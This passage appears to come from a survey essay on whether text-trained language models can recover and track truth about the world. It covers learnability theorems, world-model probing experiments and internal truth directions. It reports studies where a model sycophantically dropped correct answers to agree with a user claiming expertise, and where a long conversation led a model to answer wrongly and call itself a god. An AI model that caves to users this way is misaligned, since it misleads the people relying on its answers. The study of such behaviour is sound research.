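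Detection is possible for exactly the same collections as identification. A learner that can identify the world can also detect falsehoods. Once its guess has settled, it checks the model's statements against that world one at a time and eventually finds any false one. Conversely, a learner with a detector can identify the world by running the detector on each candidate world as if the candidate were a model. The text eventually rules out every candidate that lacks some true statement. Each wrong candidate that remains contains all the truths and at least one falsehood, so the detector eventually flags it. If the learner always guesses the first unflagged candidate on the list that fits the text, it will end up with the right one.

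These results depend on the example's corpus containing no denials. Suppose instead that for every statement, either it or its denial is true, and that the corpus eventually contains every true statement and every true denial. Then "the lamp was dark on night 42" would eventually appear. No world's set of truths could be a proper subset of another's, because if the smaller set lacked a statement, it would contain that statement's denial, and the larger set would then contain both, which is a contradiction. Every collection would therefore meet Angluin's condition, and the impossibility would no longer hold.

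Real text is far less complete than that, because people rarely bother to deny what nobody has claimed. So how serious the obstacle is depends on what people happen to write down as well as on logic.

### Labelled false statements

Gold also proved that a learner can identify the target in any countable collection, meaning one that can be arranged in a list, if it sees every string in the domain with a correct label saying whether the string belongs to the target. The learner guesses the first candidate in the list that fits all the labels so far. Every wrong candidate listed before the target disagrees with some label that the learner eventually sees. In the lighthouse case, a "false" label on "the lamp was lit on night 42" eliminates the world in which the lamp was always lit.

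Detection becomes even simpler with such labels. The detector can permanently flag the model once a statement that the model would make appears with the label "false". This works for every collection, but it involves no inference, because the detector finds an error only after someone has labelled that very statement.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, suggest that feedback in post-training could be crucial for reducing errors because it provides negative examples. The mathematics supports this only if someone can supply the labels. The theorem requires a correct label for every statement, so the labeller must already know what the learner does not. If the labellers shared false beliefs and their labels all matched another candidate world, the learner would identify that world instead of the actual one. Whether real labels are good enough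 to avoid this is an empirical question. A test program or a measuring instrument can supply labels without anyone knowing the answer beforehand, but only for statements that it can check.

### Making true statements without knowing the world

A learner that can't identify the world may still be able to produce true statements about it. Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed Gold's game so that the learner has to produce new strings from the target language instead of identifying it. They proved that a learner can do this for every countable collection of infinite languages, even against the adversary.

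An example with integers shows how this can happen. Suppose the target is either all the integers or all of them except one. A learner can always output an integer that has not yet appeared and that it has not already output. It makes at most one mistake, but it never determines whether an integer is missing. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method revises its candidates as new strings arrive, and it may end up drawing on an ever narrower part of the target.

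The failure of identification doesn't make truthfulness impossible, because a system can be truthful, even in the strict sense, by staying silent when it is unsure.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections, a large class of models, including those that predict the next token, cannot both avoid falsehoods and eventually cover every truth. This holds even if the text is a random sample and no adversary chooses its order. A learner that also gets negative examples can do both for any countable collection. For truthfulness training without negative examples, the choice is between a model that says less and one that sometimes says false things.

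*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) measures this trade-off by letting a learner keep making errors forever at a limited rate. In its setting, an adversary permanently withholds some of the true strings. If the adversary reveals only a tenth of them, the best earlier guarantee for a learner that eventually stops making errors is that it covers a twentieth of the true strings. The paper's algorithm mixes safe outputs with exploratory guesses, and the share of its outputs that are wrong shrinks towards zero. It is guaranteed to cover nine tenths of the true strings, which is everything the adversary withheld. So a learner that must eventually stop making errors can miss nearly all the true strings it was never shown.

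Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) show in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that for every positive error rate, there are collections that a learner can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. For some other collections, tolerating more errors does not help, because an adversary can prevent the learner from ever producing a correct new string. These collections are uncountable, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result does not cover them.

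### False statements in the corpus

The identification and detection results above all assume that the corpus contains no errors. Kalavasis and colleagues even exclude mistakes copied from the training data, such as "The Earth is flat", from their definition of hallucination. The theorems therefore do not directly support the prediction that a model will adopt falsehoods that appear consistently in its corpus. Kalai and colleagues, whose statistical argument makes the same assumption, point out that errors in the data could raise the model's error rate further.

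*Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption and proves that a learner can still generate true strings for every countable collection if and only if the false fraction of the text shrinks to zero. A simple case shows why a constant fraction is too much. Suppose the target is either the even numbers or the odd numbers, and the text runs 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. The text contains all of both sets, so it fits both targets equally well, and half of it is false either way. The learner can't safely generate any number, because no number belongs to both sets. This is the two-world argument in its original form, with false statements making the texts identical.

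Coverage is even more sensitive to errors. Mehrotra and colleagues required the learner to cover a positive share of the target, and found that no method can do this for every countable collection if the text contains infinitely many errors, however rare. A method can succeed when errors are sufficiently rare and the adversary must present examples roughly from simple to difficult, much as a curriculum does.

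Li and Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing the Effect of Noise in Language Generation in the Limit*, study learners that must be correct after a number of examples that doesn't depend on the order of presentation. They find that for some collections of languages, a single false string makes this impossible. But if a learner can cope with one false string, it can cope with any fixed number of them.

The share of false statements in a web corpus has no obvious reason to shrink towards zero as the corpus grows. But no adversary places these errors where they do the most damage, so their effect on a model depends on whether they are arranged in a way that makes a false world fit the corpus as well as the actual one does.

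### Worst cases and likely ones

To prove that a task is impossible in this framework, it is enough to find, for each learner, one world and one text on which it fails. Such a proof gives little information about how often a learner would fail. Suzuki's *Hallucinations are statistically negligible* makes a related point about results from the theory of computation. Those results show that a model must give wrong answers to infinitely many inputs, but the probability of meeting one of those inputs can still be close to zero.

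The theorems also concern what happens in the limit. If there are only finitely many candidates, a learner can always identify the target eventually, so the lighthouse problem disappears if there is a last possible night. But there may be no bound on how long this takes. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give the example of two languages, one with all strings and the other with only strings of even length. However many even-length strings the learner has seen, an odd-length one might come next. A guarantee that the learner will eventually be right is therefore of little use to someone who needs an answer now.

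These games also don't reward a learner for good judgement about which worlds are likely. Suppose 20 reports about the lamp all concern the first 41 nights. If the lamp had been lit for 82 nights, and each report described one of those nights at random, the chance that all 20 would fall in the first 41 would be about one in a million. The learner would have good reason to think that the lamp went out around night 41. Kalavasis and colleagues' result still holds under random sampling because they allow any pattern of reporting, including one in which people hardly ever mention the later nights. The lack of reports about later nights is therefore evidence that the lamp went out only if the learner knows something about when people write things down.

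The same applies to a preference for simple hypotheses. After reading that the lamp was lit on each of the first 1,000 nights, a learner with this preference might conclude that it is lit every night, rather than that it went out forever on night 1,001. In Gold's game this counts as a failure because the learner would be wrong in one of the candidate worlds, even though it may well be right in the actual one. We can't learn from a theorem about all possible worlds how often such a preference leads to the truth in the actual world.

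## Do models trained only on text recover the structure of the world?

Models trained only on text recover a good deal of the world's structure, so Prediction 1 is false in its strong form. But the structure they recover is often coarse, and some models predict very well without a coherent representation of what they are predicting. Even if a model's internal structure matched the world's perfectly, that match would not determine which world the model represents.

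### A board game learned from lists of moves

Games make a good first test because researchers know exactly what the "world" is. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6. The researchers gave the model no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours.

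After training, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorizing the training games couldn't explain this. When Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, compared with about 25% on the untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes also work if they are trained to predict "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, because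 the model represents the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this board. They changed the activations until the probe read a board with one square altered, then checked whether the predicted moves suited the new board. Across 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it missed. It would have averaged 2.68 if its predictions had not changed. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where the average was 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later found the board layout in seven language models they trained on the game.

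These results refute the general claim that a learner can't infer what produced sequences of symbols from the sequences themselves. But Othello is an easy case. A list of moves completely determines the board, and the lists contain no mistakes, whereas ordinary text leaves out most things and contains errors.

### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map of the world in Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta. They ran the names of almost 40,000 places through each model and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The probe for the largest model scored 0.91 on places left out of its training. Probes for the same model scored 0.84 on the death years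 of historical figures, but only 0.36 on locations within New York City. On all six datasets, probes did better with larger Llama-2 models than with smaller ones.

Prediction 1 ruled out this result. However, a probe can supply structure that the model lacks. Gurnee and Tegmark describe a possible case in which a model represents only which country each place is in. A probe could learn each country's location from the researchers' labels, and then put every French town in the middle of France. The probe's output would look like a rough map of the world, but the geometry would come entirely from the labels.

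To check for this, they retrained the probes repeatedly, leaving out one whole country each time. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out of the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction relative to other places, but in the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself represents the geometry, because features for regions other than countries could have the same effect.

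*World Properties without World Models* (2026) gives a further reason for caution. It applies the same kind of probe to static word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it. Probes on these vectors reproduce much of the result. Where language models do better, it is mostly in putting places in the right country and people in the right century, not in the finer detail a map or timeline would provide. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) explains why such simple methods work. How often two place names appear together depends mainly on the distance between the places, and the paper proves that this pattern is enough to produce a map-like arrangement in word embeddings.

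Both papers weaken the case that language models reason with a map. They also make Prediction 1 less plausible, because if simple word statistics contain a rough map, text almost certainly carries enough information for one.

### Presence and use

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the output changes, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. There is less evidence of this kind for ordinary language models. Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons that track dates. When they held one of these neurons at different values, the smallest Llama-2 model changed its predictions of the decade in which a song, film or book appeared. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found more fragmented representations in language models solving spatial puzzles. Probes for the relevant spatial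 quantities reached an R² of only about 0.4 at best, different kinds of puzzle relied on largely different features, and those features had little influence on the model's decisions.

### Taxi routes

The strongest evidence against coherent world models comes from *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers doubted that good predictions are strong evidence of a world model, and they illustrate why with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the whole grid is full. A model that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

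They trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, mapped as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW". One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under slightly altered distances, and a third from random walks. Almost all of the turns the models predicted were legal. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of the pairs of places it hadn't seen together.

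Vafa and colleagues then used a stricter test, which checked whether a model treats two routes alike when they lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. A model with a coherent map should do so, because any continuation that is legal after one route is legal after the other. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the random-walk model scored 0.50 and the other two scored 0.10 and 0.05. When Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the random-walk model's routes, it included streets that ran in impossible directions and others that would have needed flyovers.

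The models were also fragile. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. Large language models had a similar weakness in logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues, but scored only 0.21 on a measure of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike.

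Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk model and came to a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then changed the activations to "move" the taxi to an intersection next to its destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model chose the turn that would reach the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and it chose it in 8% of cases when they used the representations of random intersections.

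Beckmann and colleagues found that the routes looked incoherent because the model sometimes lost track of the taxi's position on a good map. The model stores thousands of intersections in overlapping directions of its activation space. On unusually long rides, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens and another intersection's signal can override it. The model then outputs a turn that would be legal at that other intersection. When they strengthened the signal for the true position, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

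When they reanalysed the other two models, they could read only 12.7% of intersections with the same accuracy in the one trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained on altered distances. The training data seem to matter most, since a shortest route shows little of what happens when a driver goes the wrong way. The design of the network matters too. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) reran the taxi experiment with changes to the setup and found that networks with more layers did much better.

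### Planetary orbits

In a second study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, the force *F* between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance *r* between them:

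F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

A model that had worked out this law from the orbits should have needed few examples. But the tested model's predicted forces followed a different, nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems, and some of these formulas left out distance. A comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. When they trained a model further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still had the right set of legal next moves. The model had recovered as much of the board as its training task required. Beckmann and colleagues found a milder version in the taxi model, which represented intersections similarly if they allowed the same turns. This grouping was useful because the model's next turn was still legal if it confused two such intersections.

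*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, without encoding that token 3,000 was next to token 3,001. The model had to learn the layout of space from scratch and did so only roughly, with an R² of 0.86. Without accurate distances, it had little chance of finding a law that depends on distance.

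Liu and colleagues gave their own models continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. These models learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Johannes Kepler had done. A model that was also restricted to the most recent positions came to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. A transformer can therefore learn the law, although the one Vafa and colleagues trained did not.

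Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law predict the same positions for a single planet, so data on its orbits could not favour either account. Which one the network learned depended on how much of the past it received as input. This is underdetermination on a small scale, and it arose even though the data contained no errors.

On current evidence, training on prediction can produce an accurate internal map that the model uses, but it doesn't do so reliably. The taxi model also shows that a model can make a false statement about something it represents correctly. Neither missing evidence nor missing reference explains why it loses track of its position on a long ride.

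### Rotated and scrambled worlds

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared the arrangement of colour words in text-only models with a standard colour space, in which the distances between colours match the differences people see. The two arrangements partly corresponded. But the relations between colour words don't show which word goes with which colour. If you shifted every colour the same distance around the colour wheel, the same words would still be neighbours.

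Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested how much help a model needs to make this last connection. They gave GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, a few labelled examples in its prompt. For directions, each example was a grid of 0s with a single 1, labelled with the 1's direction. They might show the model only north, east and northeast, then test it on south or west. For colours, each example paired a name with a three-number colour code. They showed the model the primary and secondary colours and one region of the colour space, such as shades of red, then tested it on another region, such as shades of blue.

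GPT-3 might have seen colour codes on the web, so Patel and Pavlick also created rotated worlds. In one, the examples label the eastern side of the grid "north" and the southern side "east". "South" then belongs on the western side, because it is still opposite "north". As a further control, they assigned the words to positions at random, so these relations no longer held. The table gives the share of GPT-3's first answers that were correct for words missing from the examples.

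| Words tested | Actual world | Rotated worlds | Scrambled world | Random guess among the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 28% | 27% | 13% | 16% |
| Compass directions | 30% | 29% | 8% | 13% |
| Colours | 23% | 21% | 11% | under 1% |

The scores were low in absolute terms, even with lenient scoring that counted "red" as correct for "deep tuscan red". Four smaller models did little better than chance on directions. But GPT-3 did almost as well in rotated worlds as in the actual one, and much worse in scrambled worlds. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a model with a memorised table of colours and codes could not have done so well in the rotated worlds, because their pairings were new.

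The rotated worlds are the closest these experiments come to Putnam's permutation argument. A rotation changes what every direction word refers to but preserves the relations between the directions. "South is opposite north" and "if you face north and turn right, you face east" both stay true. Text that describes only these relations is equally true in the actual and rotated worlds, so a model that learned directions from such text should do equally well in both. GPT-3 did, and it needed only a few examples to identify which world it was in.

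Putnam's permutation goes further. It also reassigns the words and symbols that one would use to give the examples, so no example could ever rule it out. Patel and Pavlick could settle the matter with examples only because they kept the grids fixed. And their grids and colour codes were themselves text, so Harnad could reply that GPT-3 had only connected symbols to more symbols. Patel and Pavlick accept that their method can't reach concepts that are hard to write down, such as what something looks like. (Models that also train on images can receive examples of a different kind.)

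### A map of which world?

A recovered map shows that a model has preserved relations between things, but not that those things exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, who used the text of *The Lord of the Rings* to recover a map of Middle-earth. If text about an invented world contains a map in the same way as text about the real one, finding a map can't show that the text is true.

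Neither the Othello moves nor the taxi routes determine which squares or streets the labels refer to. The rules of Othello still hold if the board is rotated by half a turn, so if "C5" named the square we call F4, and every other label were switched in the same way, every game in the data would still be legal. Similarly, an imaginary city with Manhattan's street plan would produce the same taxi data, and so the same model.

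The philosopher Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), agrees that a matching structure is not enough for a model to represent real things, but thinks it could be enough if the match plays the right role in how the model works. Beckmann and colleagues argue that their taxi model meets such a condition, since it uses its map to choose turns. That may help with the complaint about reference, but a model of the imaginary city would use its map in the same way, so this use doesn't show which city the map represents.

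Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that meaning consists mostly of relations. Postage stamps, for example, could be made of clear glass or be too small to see, and intelligent ants might use pheromones. People would recognise all of these as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to a letter to have it delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word's meaning is its role among other concepts, such as payment and delivery, and what the word refers to is an optional part of that role. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", refer to no obvious object.

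Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the octopus in Bender and Koller's story understands something about coconuts, although it lacks other parts of the concept, such as what a coconut looks like. They think experiments should settle how much of a concept's role a model can learn from text, and cite the colour experiments as partial evidence that it can learn a good deal. Patel and Pavlick's results with rotated worlds fit this view well, because GPT-3 seems to have learned how the directions relate to each other before anyone told it which was which.

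If Piantadosi and Hill are right, the complaint that a model's words mean nothing is much weaker, but the complaint about evidence still stands. One of their examples is "king of San Francisco", a phrase that people can understand and reason with even though no such person exists. If there were a king, they write, he would live in the Presidio, a park in the city. A model could learn everything about the role of this concept, including where the king would live, and still need other evidence to find out that San Francisco has no king.

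## What does a model's internal sense of truth track?

To state truths, a model needs a way to mark which of the claims it has learned are facts. Many models carry such a signal in their activations. According to Prediction 2, the signal follows whatever the corpus repeats consistently, including errors. The most detailed account of how the signal could arise supports this, and experiments with fiction and role-play suggest the same. But most of the evidence comes from statements such as "Paris is in France", which are both true and almost universally repeated.

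### Truth directions

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to tell true statements from false ones using only a language model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that a linear probe can do this. The truth directions they found also worked for other topics and sentence structures.

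Pretraining text isn't labelled as true or false, so it is not obvious why such a direction should exist. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A model that recognises the first claim as false can therefore better predict what comes next.

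### One hidden bit

To study this, Ravfogel and colleagues built a toy world in which every training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′. The first two are a subject and an attribute, such as "the capital of France" and "Paris", and the last two are another such pair. Each subject x has one correct attribute, g(x). In each example, a hidden variable T is true with probability ρ, in which case both attributes are correct. Otherwise, both are random draws from the set A of all attributes.

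Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes and now has to predict y′. If it ignores T, it does best by giving the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/|A| and every other attribute (1 − ρ)/|A|. If it knows T, it can be certain when T is true and spread its probability evenly when T is false. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the token that came next. As the number of attributes grows, the gap between the two losses approaches the entropy of the coin:

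H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Using T reduces the loss most when ρ = 0.5, by a full bit per prediction. When ρ = 0.99, it reduces the loss by only about 0.081 bits, mostly on the rare false examples. With 512 attributes, a model that doesn't use T has a loss of about 15.6 bits on each random attribute, because it assigns most of the probability to the correct one. A model that uses T has a loss of 9 bits. This difference of 6.6 bits occurs in 1% of examples, so it contributes 0.066 bits on average.

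The model never receives T, but whether the first attribute, y, is correct nearly determines it. If y is wrong, T must be false, and if y is right, T is very probably true, because a random draw from 512 attributes rarely picks the correct one.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a small one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) on these examples, with ρ = 0.99. It learned in two phases. Within the first 1,000 batches, it memorised the correct attributes and predicted them with near certainty, even when the first half of the example was false. A linear probe began to separate true examples from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute when the first half was false. This second phase came later when false examples were rarer. It still occurred when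 only one example in 1,000 was false, but never when all the examples were true.

### How the signal becomes linear

A simpler version of the model, with fixed token vectors, shows where the direction comes from. The trained layer responds to a subject by adding the vector for its correct attribute and subtracting the vector for the subject itself. It responds to an attribute the other way round, by adding the subject that the attribute belongs to and subtracting the attribute. If e(·) is a token's vector as an input and u(·) its vector as a possible output, the layer's response to x and y together is proportional to

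β₁u(g(x)) − β₂u(y) + α₂e(g⁻¹(y)) − α₁e(x)

where all four weights are positive and g⁻¹(y) is the subject that y belongs to. When y is the correct attribute, g(x) is y and g⁻¹(y) is x, so the terms cancel in pairs, at least partly. When y is wrong, nothing cancels. The squared length of the sum is greater after a false statement by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

A linear probe can't detect a difference in length directly, because the short vectors lie near the centre with the long ones all around them, and no flat boundary can separate the two groups. But transformers contain a normalisation step that rescales every vector to a standard length. Before this step, each vector includes a component that is the same in every example because it encodes the token's position. Suppose this component is 1, and the whole vector has length 2 after a true statement and 4 after a false one. Rescaling both vectors to length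 1 changes the component to 0.5 and 0.25, and a threshold between those numbers separates true from false. In the fully trained one-layer model, probes failed before this step and succeeded after it.

Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism. In saved versions of Pythia-6.9B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, they found no sign that normalisation created the signal, which built up gradually over many layers. The two phases were also less distinct. After 10,000 training steps, the model completed 55% of the test facts correctly, and a probe for whether the preceding statements were true scored 0.67, where 0.5 is chance. By the end of training, the figures were about 88% and 0.83.

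In the toy world, "true" means "most frequent in the training data". If the generator had paired France with Rome in 99% of examples, the model would have memorised Rome, the same terms would have cancelled, and the direction would have marked "Paris" as false. Prediction 2 therefore holds there by construction, but the experiment does show that a model trained only on prediction can build a truth signal without any access to the facts.

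Under this hypothesis, the signal can differ from simple frequency because it depends on whether a claim tends to appear alongside true or false statements. If a false claim is very common but appears mostly on pages full of other falsehoods, marking it as false would help a model predict the rest of those pages. But an error that careful textbooks repeat appears among true statements, so marking it as true would help.

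### Do falsehoods cluster in real text?

The explanation applies to real models only if true and false statements cluster in real text. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this using *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which classifies more than 112,000 events in a collection of articles. Among the events with a definite label in the training portion, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be "certain-false" in about 0.044% of cases. The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice that.

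The certain-false label in *MAVEN-FACT* marks events that, according to the article, certainly did not happen, rather than statements that are false. In one example, a driver braked but "was unable to stop in time". The event "stop" is labelled certain-false, although the sentence may be accurate. The annotators judged each event from the text alone, so if an article had confidently described a battle that never took place, they would have labelled the battle certain-true.

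The figures therefore show that reports of things not happening cluster, as one would expect in an article about a cancelled concert or a failed rescue. Some of this clustering may come from the annotation rules, one of which was that if an event certainly didn't happen, the events linked to it as preconditions should also be labelled certainly false. To test the hypothesis itself, researchers would need articles whose claims had been checked against independent evidence.

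Some indirect support comes from Llama-3-8B, a model trained on ordinary text. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability it gave the correct answer was about 4.5 times lower after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. When they pushed the activations along the truth direction, that probability tended to rise again, even after false sentences. We would expect this if the model had learned that false statements tend to appear together, but it might also reflect a more general tendency to continue whatever pattern the prompt has set.

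### Truth or something that goes with it

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected in 2023 that a probe can succeed by detecting something that merely correlates with truth. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, they found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements, which a classifier that had learned to detect truth should have handled.

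In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) traced this failure through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They trained a probe at each layer on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested it on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A perfect probe scores 1, guessing scores 0.5, and a probe that always ranks them backwards scores 0.

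By layer 4 the probe was almost perfect on the original sentences, but from layer 4 to layer 10 it scored close to 0 on the negated ones. A probe that detected whether a city and a country belong together would produce the same pattern, because "The city of Paris is not in France" contains a matching pair and is false. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe handled both sorts of sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann's objection was therefore right about some probes, but others can handle negation.

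Poulis and colleagues also found that probes transferred poorly to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on the two-city version, which a model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57 on the five-city version, while a probe trained on five cities scored 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation did badly on sums with two or three. Putting "Is the following correct?" before each simple factual statement also changed the truth direction, leaving it almost at right angles to the old one.

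One result is harder to explain by word associations. At a late layer, a probe trained only on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average for statements about cities. The sums and the city statements share almost no vocabulary, and a model can judge a sum it has never seen in writing. So at least part of the signal seems to track correctness in general, including correctness the model has worked out for itself.

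In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that models have many truth directions, some of which work for almost every kind of statement and others for only one. They tested five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and facts within fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others.

The same probes were close to useless at detecting flattery. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again with a made-up user who claimed expertise and endorsed an answer. They collected the cases in which the model abandoned its first answer for the user's. Probes for the other kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these cases. Post-training partly causes this failure. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction scored 0.74 in the base model and 0.62 in the version trained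 for chat.

A probe trained on all the data together did well on everything, so Ying and colleagues conclude that a general direction exists and that probes trained on narrow data miss it. But the model may not use it. In a smaller Llama model, they changed the activations along each direction and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers to wrong ones. Changes along most of the specialised directions increased this preference slightly, while changes along the general direction reduced it. A probe trained on enough varied examples may combine signals that the model itself keeps separate.

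### Fiction, pretence and role-play

The fictional statements bear most directly on Prediction 2. Ying and colleagues counted "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true and altered versions of it as false. Probes trained on empirical facts sorted the fictional statements well, even though Frodo and Mordor don't exist. Readers would also call the sentence true, meaning true in the story, so the model has made no mistake. But the signal is much the same for Frodo's journey as for the boiling point of water, so it can't by itself show which statements describe the actual world.

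Ying and colleagues also tried to separate what is true from what the user expects. They told the model, "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world", followed this with true and false statements, and counted the true ones as lies because they violated the instruction. A probe that tracked literal truth should have got the labels backwards and scored near 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations should have scored near 1. The probes trained on ordinary truths again scored about 0.55, so neither description fits them.

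Conversations can reverse the signal. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 using yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that today was "opposite day" and showed it two questions with wrong answers. After that, the probe rated wrong answers to new science questions as more factual than right ones.

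That probe might have detected only which answer the situation called for. So Lampinen and colleagues trained new probes on a mixture of normal and opposite-day examples, until they had a direction that picked out the factual answer in both. They tested it on longer conversations, including one in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The probe still rated general science questions roughly as before, but it again favoured the wrong answers to questions related to the conversation. The model's own answers also changed, from 78% correct on the chakra questions at the start to none correct after the conversation.

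Scripts written by other models caused the same reversal, so it didn't depend on the model having produced the conversation itself. In a staged debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the signal swung back and forth with each change of speaker. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than a change in what the model knows, since a lasting change of belief probably wouldn't reverse at every turn. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the model had supposedly written at the user's request, barely moved the signal. There were few conversations, and the right answers about consciousness are disputed, but the chakra questions have clearer answers and gave the same result.

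Models also seem to handle well-known fiction differently from invented facts. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models lists of 100 statements to treat as background, then asked whether true statements were correct. Some lists came from well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's home town. Others named places that nobody had ever written about, such as "Norminsk". Models generally withdrew more true statements when given the invented lists, often more than half of those they had previously accepted. One possible explanation is that a model has learned from its corpus to keep Bikini Bottom apart from real geography, but has learned no such thing about Norminsk.

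A later study measured how far the signal for one statement depends on others. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that is equally sure that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. Its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of the other statements x that the model does not reject for which

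Pr(P | x) > t

where t is the lowest probability at which the model counts as believing something. They estimate Pr(P | x) by probing the sentence "Given x, P". When they compared beliefs that a model held equally strongly, the less stable ones moved more under challenge in 83% of the combinations of model and subject area.

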